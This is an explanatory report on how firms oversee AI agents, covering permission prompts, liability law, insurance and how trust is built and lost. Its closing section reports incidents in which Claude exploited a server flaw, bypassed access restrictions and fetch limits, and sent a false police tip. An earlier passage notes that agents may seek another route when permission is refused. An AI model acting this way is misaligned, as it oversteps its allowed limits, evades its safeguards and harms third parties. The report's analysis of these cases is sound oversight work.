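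Poor review can also distort decisions about when to reduce supervision. The Utah acne-prescription pilot can move to lighter review partly because its software reaches 95% agreement with physicians, but a physician who approved every prescription unread would produce 100% agreement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, since a decline may mean that they are giving in rather than that the agent is improving. To tell which, a firm needs to know how many errors there were to catch, and one way to know is to plant some.

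Anthropic responded to its results by making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Users can still choose to approve commands themselves, and those who had already picked a setting kept it. Large corporate customers initially had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those three plans. *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in starting mode in current versions of Claude Code for the terminal and the code editor VS Code.

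A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission prompts switched off, so the new default, an automated check, could add oversight for those users. It removed a step that had slowed other users down. Business customers who adopted the automated check produced about 25% more pull requests, though busier teams may have been more eager to adopt it.

To make this change, Anthropic only had to show that its automated check caught more than people did, not that Claude was reliable enough to go unchecked. One company could then remove a human step for a large number of users within weeks. Where human review is mostly a formality, it may slow AI deployment much less than it appears to.

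Programmers who review one another's changes also learn how the product works, which helps them repair it later. A firm that drops review because reviewers catch few errors may lose some of that understanding, and neither reversals nor detection rates would show the loss.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Review has to happen before an agent acts if the action could delete the only copy of a customer database or send money to a stranger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because the automated check misses some dangerous actions.

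Even weak human review can be worthwhile if people review only high-stakes actions. Suppose one of an agent's 10,000 actions would destroy $1 million of data, and an automated check has an 89% chance of stopping it. The remaining expected loss is $110,000. A person who catches 5% of what the check misses would reduce that loss by $5,500. At $2 a review, reviewing all 10,000 actions would cost $20,000, far more than it saves. But if only 100 of the actions are irreversible, and the dangerous one is among them, reviewing only those would cost $200 for the same reduction.

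The reviewer would probably also catch more than 5%, because reviewing 100 prompts is less tiring than reviewing 10,000, and the dangerous action would be one in 100 rather than one in 10,000.

Fewer prompts may not be enough by themselves. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Most had chosen to be asked each time, and they usually approved the action when asked.

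Permission prompts also have to help people judge what is at stake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that a prompt should show whether the user could undo the action. Its participants described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. The study also warns that an agent may look for another route when a user refuses permission. Someone who blocks one command for deleting a database may therefore also need to reject the plan to delete it.

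*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approve-or-reject prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which is some evidence that people would use such a review. But a sound plan can contain a badly written command, so a person may need to inspect both the plan and the command before an irreversible step.

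Firms can also change the reviewer's working conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skills needed to judge the AI's work. It also recommends that approvals come from people who don't benefit from them. For example, a colleague responsible for keeping the database running has more reason to read a risky change carefully than a programmer who needs it approved to meet a deadline.

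Epping and colleagues tested a way to keep reviewers alert to rare errors. On a platform for labeling medical images, they mixed in images with known answers and gave people feedback on those. Only 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells, but people missed fewer of them when half of the feedback images did. A firm could similarly mix simulated dangerous actions into the prompts and tell reviewers at once when they approve one. This takes more of the reviewers' time, which is easier to justify for 100 irreversible actions than for 10,000 routine ones.

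## Who pays when a delegated task goes wrong

A firm's spending on catching an AI's errors depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for. *Liability exposure* is the loss a person or firm expects to bear under the law when a delegated task goes wrong. It roughly equals the chance that an error leads to a successful claim times the payment, plus the cost of fighting claims.

In the running example, where an error costs $10,000, suppose customers bear the whole loss and have to claim it back from the firm. If all of them succeed, the firm's break-even error rate is still 1.49%. If half do, it rises to about 2%, and if only one in ten does, to 5.9%. If none do, the firm would gain by delegating however bad the AI was, at least until customers left.

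A liability rule can stop a firm from using an AI that does more harm than good. It holds back worthwhile uses only if firms expect to pay more than the cost of the harm they cause, or to pay more for an AI's error than for the same error by a clerk.

### Three grounds for a claim

Under *negligence*, a person or firm pays for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia applied this rule to an airline's use of a chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares and read in its reply that he could claim the discount after travel, which contradicted another page of the airline's website. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded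 Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. Both decisions make it harder for a firm to save money by leaving verification to its customers.

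A firm that took reasonable care is not negligent, even if its AI does harm. If a well-tested agent deletes a stranger's database, and no reasonable precaution would have prevented it, the stranger bears the loss. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties.

Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. Suppose an AI system that controls a shower lets the water get too hot and burns a child. In a negligence claim, the family has to show that the maker designed or tested the system carelessly, but in a strict liability claim they have to show only that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the burn. An occasional error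 is not always a defect, because people are not entitled to expect every product, such as a brainstorming tool, to be right every time.

*Professional responsibility* falls on a licensed person who puts their name to the work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records a $5,000 fine and an order to write to the client and the judges involved. The lawyers were responsible even though the software had done the research, because they had vouched for the brief by filing it.

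### European law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability to software, including AI. It also covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) warns small Austrian firms that as long as makers control the software, they can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update.

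People harmed by a complex system often can't show what went wrong inside it. The directive gives them better access to the maker's evidence, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link unless the maker disproves it, as HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains. In most countries, though not in Finland, makers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a lot for AI, whose makers often can't predict how it will fail.

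Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that, after a correction to the text, the directive covers products placed on the market after December 8. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. AI developers change their products so often that few are likely to stay under the old rules for long.

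Many countries will probably miss the deadline. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. On December 4, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law implements it, so victims in the late countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

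Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A customer whose agent pays the wrong supplier therefore needs another basis for a claim, such as breach of contract, which the directive leaves available. But the contract may put the loss on the customer, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

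The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI firms to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a Socialist member discuss one difficulty, which is how to divide responsibility among the companies that develop a model, build a product on it and put it to use.

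### American law in December 2026

The US has no general federal statute on who pays for an AI's mistakes. In August, Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Victims otherwise depend mainly on state law. Most courts that have considered the question do not treat electronic data as a product for strict liability, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025). Someone harmed by software may therefore have to prove negligence in the US but not in Europe.

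The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would change this by defining AI systems as products. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that victims could sue developers and deployers in federal court, and that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. Congress has not passed the bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one newer proposal, a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws.

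The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act against instructions. If the experts are right, victims might lose the lawsuits the White House is relying on.

State AI laws are also unsettled. Colorado passed a broad AI Act, and xAI sued to block it in April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case against the state, the court stopped enforcement within three weeks of the suit, and legislators advanced a narrower replacement (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In August, the state's attorney general proposed rules to implement the Colorado AI Act, according to Proskauer, so regulation there has continued in some form.

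A federal override of state AI rules might leave most liability for delegated tasks unchanged. The proposed Great American AI Act would block state rules on model development for three years, but it would preserve general state laws and rules on how firms use AI, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026). A claim like Moffatt's rests on that kind of general law.

### Why a person still signs

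Invented citations are the best-documented case of professionals getting into trouble over AI. Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases held 2,334 decisions worldwide by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). US decisions in the database that involve a lawyer numbered 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10 (Vaquill AI, 2026, *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*).

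The number of cases worldwide each quarter now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may be due to incomplete collection, since recent decisions take time to find and Charlotin told Bloomberg Government, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that keeping up was starting to feel like too much. Courts also miss some invented citations, so the count is a minimum.

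Courts and clients want a signature partly because it identifies someone they can punish. A court can fine a lawyer and a licensing board can end a career, but neither can do much to a language model. Signing also gives the lawyer a reason to check, though whether that reason is strong enough depends on the penalty. Suppose an AI puts an invented case into one brief in 100, the court notices half the time, and checking the citations costs $200 in lawyer time. A $5,000 fine adds only $25 to the expected cost of each unchecked brief, so the fine alone doesn't justify checking. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500 over fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government. A penalty that size would add about $298 to the expected cost of each unchecked brief, which is more than the $200 cost of checking.

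Penalties have grown. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports $109,700 in sanctions and costs against one Oregon lawyer early in 2026. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may matter more than financial penalties.

A lawyer can easily look up whether a case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A professional's signature is much less useful where errors are hard to see. Doctors in the trials described earlier followed flawed AI advice even though, at least in ordinary practice, they are responsible for their diagnoses. A professional who has to sign 200 documents a day may mainly serve to take the blame for errors.

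### Insurers as gatekeepers

Many firms insure against liability, so an insurer's view of AI can matter as much as a court's. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US policies, has written three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out what they remove:

| Form | Cover removed where generative AI is involved |
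|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

CG 40 48, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes any "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) "arising out of" generative AI. That wording could be read to exclude a claim where AI played only a small part. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. That exclusion applies even when the customer fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

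Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. A lawyer and a drafter of the ISO forms both told Insurance Journal in July that it was too early to say. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that the broadest form is beginning to appear on policies. A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover AI errors by default.

Insurers have little claims data to use in pricing AI risks. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle used this to argue against broad exclusions, a position that suits Marsh's business of arranging cover. An insurer could equally treat the lack of claims as a reason for caution, because it has few past losses from which to estimate future ones.

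In the running example, insuring the person's errors at cost adds $100 a task, which brings the person's total to $150. The AI, at $1 a task, is cheaper only if its insurance costs less than $149. An insurer that guesses the AI errs 3% of the time will charge at least $300, so an insured firm keeps the person even if the AI actually errs only 0.5% of the time.

An insurer may also charge extra because an AI's errors can be correlated, so many customers who use the same model could file claims in the same week.

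An insurer's refusal to cover a use of AI can rule out that use, however low the error rate. Construction clients often require builders to carry liability cover, and Gallagher warns that a gap in that cover can put a builder in breach of contract or weaken its bids. A builder may therefore have to give up an accurate AI scheduling tool if its insurer won't cover it.

Other insurers see an opportunity, and from January 1, 2027, Cowbell will sell a separate policy to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output, among other triggers. It may cover money sent to the wrong place, usage charges an agent runs up while stuck in a loop, and third-party claims.

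Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a startup called Harbor that plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Insurance normally weakens a firm's incentive to prevent errors. Monitoring could restore some of that incentive and produce the loss records that insurers lack. Catalini and colleagues expect liability underwriting to be one of the more valuable businesses in an economy where AI does most of the work. If they are right, insurers could speed up delegation, because a firm that can't survive a rare $1 million error may be able to afford a premium against it.

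### When not using AI becomes negligent

Liability can also push firms towards AI. The US judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a comparison. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

An AI tool can be the precaution in Hand's test. Suppose one scan in 100 shows a tumour, a radiologist misses 5% of tumours alone and 3% with an AI's help, and each miss causes $500,000 of harm. The tool then prevents two misses in every 10,000 scans, or $100 of harm per scan. A radiologist who works without it is careless by Hand's test if it costs $20 a scan, but not if it costs $150.

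Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device.

Medicine is harder to move this way. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other competent doctors do, so a doctor who avoids AI is fairly safe from liability while most colleagues avoid it too. Once most doctors use it, the same rule makes the few who don't more likely to be found liable. Liability could therefore delay adoption at first and then speed it up, perhaps abruptly.

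In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors as jurors would. When an AI recommended standard treatment, participants were more favourable to doctors who followed the advice than to those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment gained no similar protection. This suggests that jurors may already judge doctors more harshly for ignoring an AI, though real jurors would hear experts from both sides.

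Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, worry that if malpractice law comes to require machine diagnosis, hospitals may stop training people who could tell when the machine is wrong. They suggest changing the law to keep doctors involved. That would be sensible if the doctors catch errors, but expensive if they mostly approve what the machine recommends or overrule it when it is right.

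The reversal might come sooner in less dramatic work. After Anthropic's test of permission prompts, a company that relied only on people to stop dangerous commands and then lost a customer's data might struggle to explain why it hadn't turned on the automated check.

### Whether liability slows adoption

Lawyers are a good test because they face personal penalties for an AI's mistakes and courts publish the results. Sanctions may have made lawyers check more, but there is little sign that sanctions have reduced their use of AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The US has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the 361 decisions counted this year represent a small risk for each of them.

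Lawsuits have not stopped firms from adopting AI either. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study that found AI-related suits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, while firms were adopting AI quickly. But most AI litigation so far has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so it is weak evidence of how firms would react to frequent claims over delegated tasks.

Some evidence points the other way. The wholesalers, retailers and builders in the PYMNTS survey mostly limit agents to looking things up. They might do this because they fear being sued or because they think the agents are unreliable, and the survey can't distinguish between the two. Insurers' exclusions show that some insurers take the risk seriously, but not that their customers have given up AI as a result.

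Liability probably slows AI deployment most where an error can injure someone, where a licensed person has to sign, or where a client demands proof of insurance. It has much less effect where losses are small, because few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If a chatbot's errors cost 1,000 passengers C$650 each and ten of them won what Moffatt did, the airline would pay about C$8,000 for C$650,000 of harm.

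## How trust is earned and lost

Passengers who can't expect compensation for a chatbot's mistakes can protect themselves by not relying on it. A firm that has to bear the consequences of an AI's errors can do the same. Both have to decide how far to trust the system, usually without knowing how often it fails.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a state of mind, while *reliance* is what people do. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system that depends on whether relying on it would turn out well. A lawyer may trust an AI's citations and still look up each one because a court rule requires it. An employee may distrust an agent and use it anyway because the firm has dropped the alternative.

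In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed decades of research on how people use automated systems and concluded that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, as language models are. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's reliability. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance on a system *misuse* and rejection of a capable one *disuse*.

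The two mistakes can have very different costs. In the running example, where an error costs $10,000, a person costs $150 per task including errors. An AI that errs 0.5% of the time costs $51, so a firm that wrongly believes the rate is 3% and keeps the person loses $99 per task through disuse. If the AI errs 5% of the time but the firm believes the rate is 0.5% and uses it, each task costs $501 and the firm loses $351 through misuse. Disuse cannot cost this firm more than $149 per task, because even a perfect AI costs $1.

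When an error costs only $200, disuse is usually the more expensive mistake. An AI that errs 5% of the time then costs $11 a task, compared with $52 for the person.

Trust can be useful without being exact. If each error costs $10,000, a firm that believes the error rate is 0.1% when it is really 1% still makes the right choice, because both rates are below the break-even rate of 1.49%.

### After people see a machine err

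Psychologists knew long before language models that people often reject a machine that predicts better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) investigated why. In the first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted the percentile rank of real business students among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

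Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each one. Others made 15 predictions of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

Choosing the model's predictions was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing one's own, but people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's.

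The result held when people chose between the model and a stranger, and when they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

It was reasonable for people who had expected more of the model to lose some confidence in it, since its predictions about students were off by about 23 percentiles on average. But accuracy can't explain why most people who had watched the model then bet on the human, even though they ended up about equally confident in both.

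Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This is more compatible with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues than it looks. In their experiments, people who hadn't watched the model were also more confident in it than in human predictions, but they lost that confidence when they saw it make mistakes.

That may help explain why recent studies of language models find so much over-reliance. Unlike the admissions officers, the doctors in Pakistan who were offered flawed ChatGPT suggestions were not told the right answer after each case. A language model's mistakes are often fluent and plausible, so a user may not notice them for a long time. That user could trust the model too much until the first obvious mistake and too little afterwards.

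*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. A firm might therefore win acceptance sooner for an AI that produces editable drafts than for one that produces final answers, though people who can edit a draft may still miss its errors.

### How long a track record has to be

A user who wants calibrated trust needs to know how much a run of successes proves. Suppose an AI gets each task wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without an error is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

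(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3 / n

After n tasks without an error, a user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time at 50 tasks a day | Time at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
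| 1% | 300 | 6 days | Under a day |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 months | 3 days |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years | 10 months |

The Princeton researchers' reliability range for unattended high-stakes work, 99.9% to 99.999%, runs from the second row of the table to the third. By the same rule, if the first 250 patients in Utah's prescription-refill pilot each had one renewal and none came to serious harm, the rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. If the same were true of all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the rate could be as high as 0.24%.

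People tend to trust systems on much less evidence. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms had first seen ten correct ones. Ten is too few for the approximation, but by the exact formula, ten correct suggestions in a row are compatible with an error rate of 26%.

A good system can easily fail a test of this kind. One that errs on 0.5% of tasks meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without an error. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. If one error occurs, the user needs about 475 tasks in total, instead of 300, to rule out an error rate of 1%.

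The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any error. If checks catch only a share D of errors, the limit becomes

e ≈ 3 / (n × D)

Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands. If reviewers catch errors at that rate, finding none in 300 tasks shows only that the error rate is below about 7%. Showing that it is below 1% would take more than 2,100 tasks with no errors found.

For a track record to justify trust, past tasks must also resemble future ones. A firm that has watched an agent handle 3,000 refunds of under $50 knows a lot about how it handles small refunds but little about how it would handle a $5,000 one. As trust grows, people tend to hand over harder work, for which the old record is weaker evidence.

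### When the developer replaces the model

A new version of a model may fail on tasks that the old one got right, so strictly speaking the count of results restarts at zero with every release. A firm that gives a model 1,000 tasks a day collects about 120,000 results in four months, by which time the developer may be replacing the model. Even if every result is right, the firm can establish only that the error rate is no higher than one in 40,000. At 50 tasks a day, the limit is one in 2,000.

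A hundred firms that each do 1,000 tasks a day could collect 300,000 results in three days by pooling their records. But they would need to do similar work, notice their errors, and admit them to one another.

The firm can apply some of the old model's record to the new one by running both on the same tasks. When the new model is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two gave different answers. Suppose the firm has established that the old model errs less than 0.1% of the time, and the two models disagree on 2% of 3,000 tasks. A person then has to check only the 60 tasks where they disagree. If the new model is right on all 60, its error rate is below about 0.2%, at slightly lower confidence. This works well for refunds, where the two answers either match or don't. It works badly for reports because the two versions always differ, so a person would have to check every one.

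Safeguards outside the model carry over more easily after an upgrade. A $100 limit on refunds caps the loss from each refund, and a log lets staff reverse a booking, whichever model is in use. A firm may also come to trust a developer whose past upgrades caused no trouble, but it will have seen few upgrades. After ten smooth ones, as after ten correct mammogram suggestions, the chance that the next one goes badly could still be 26%.

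A firm also can't assume that an upgrade will be more consistent than the model it replaces, given the Princeton researchers' results.

### How much freedom users give an agent

People rarely do these calculations, but their behaviour shows how much they are willing to rely on an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude, through Claude Code and through software that customers had built on the company's models.

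Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

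Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: beginners approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but some interruptions are not safety checks. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to prevent harm.

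The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as new users arrived. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

The rise was smooth across model releases. If capability were the only limit, each release should have produced a jump, so Anthropic suggests that users were gradually building trust and trying more ambitious tasks. It uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy people give them. As further evidence, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

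The rise in auto-approval may reflect default settings rather than growing trust. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have wanted auto-approval from the start and taken a while to turn it on. Many new users now start with the automated check instead, so they can let the agent run without deciding to trust it.

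The experienced users may also have been unusual. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who used an agent that often may have trusted it more from the start, and those who lost trust early probably never reached 750 sessions. The rise could therefore partly reflect who kept using Claude Code rather than individual users coming to trust it more.

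Whether there is an overhang also depends on how reliable an agent has to be. Anthropic contrasts its longest runs with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. On the constant-hazard curve, which assumes the risk of failure is the same at every point in a task, METR's estimate implies 99% success only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less. A user who needs 99% reliability and supervises the agent closely may be trusting it the right amount, in which case little capability is going unused.

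The overhang is more convincing where mistakes are easy to catch and repair, as they often are in programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) on Anthropic's public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, though counting individual actions exaggerates software's share because programming agents take so many. But programmers can also run code to test it, whereas checking a legal or medical answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic expects this could slow the growth of trust in those fields.

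### What firms tell surveys

Surveys cover more kinds of work, but they measure what people say. According to PYMNTS, companies are using AI in more of their operations than ever while trusting it less to act alone. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports similar results from 1,100 developers and technology professionals surveyed by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Agent use had risen sharply over the year, but most organisations still limited what agents could do alone, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

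Other surveys suggest that firms give AI much more freedom. More than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, according to *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with an industry in which every firm limits agents to looking things up. The surveys probably reached different kinds of firms, and a company can truthfully say its AI acts on its own if one agent sorts email unsupervised.

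Survey figures such as VentureBeat's, which fell from 75% to 56% in a month, are hard to interpret. Plumb reports that only 32% of organisations already let some changes through without human review, and the other 24% counted in the 56% were still preparing to. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

August's sample had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 19-point fall. The larger number of senior buyers in August doesn't explain it either, because the share among them fell even further, from 88% to 61%.

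But VentureBeat drew a separate sample each month from readers and panel members who chose to take part. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Firms seldom adopt software that quickly, so the August respondents may have come from different kinds of firms. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many firms are cautious, but they only weakly support the claim that firms changed their minds in a month.

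They have reasons for caution. Of the organisations that test their AI before release, 61% told VentureBeat that in the past year at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similarly high figure from another survey.

These are percentages of firms, not of agents' actions, and a firm that uses agents heavily will eventually see something go wrong. Even if an agent exceeded its instructions in only one of every 1,000 tasks on average, 63% of firms that had given it 1,000 tasks would have seen it happen at least once.

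Technical knowledge doesn't generally seem to make people trust AI more. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) describes a survey in which people with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI. Experienced Claude Code users, however, gave their agent more freedom than beginners did. This may be because a programmer can often discard a bad change before anyone uses it, while a mistake in running a company's live systems can cut off customers at once.

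### Withdrawing trust

Developers sometimes withdraw trust from their own models. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

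The best-known case began on July 18, when a test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips to the police. Claude wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms.

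The tip went to spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. The company said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

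Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had already paused some training by the start of September, after earlier unauthorised actions. The models in those earlier incidents were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test, and in one case an outside company's test environment had mistakenly been left open to the internet.

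Stopping all evaluations because of a few nearly harmless incidents might look like algorithm aversion, since one failure in a long record should usually change an estimate only a little. For example, if an agent makes its first error in 300,000 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 63,000.

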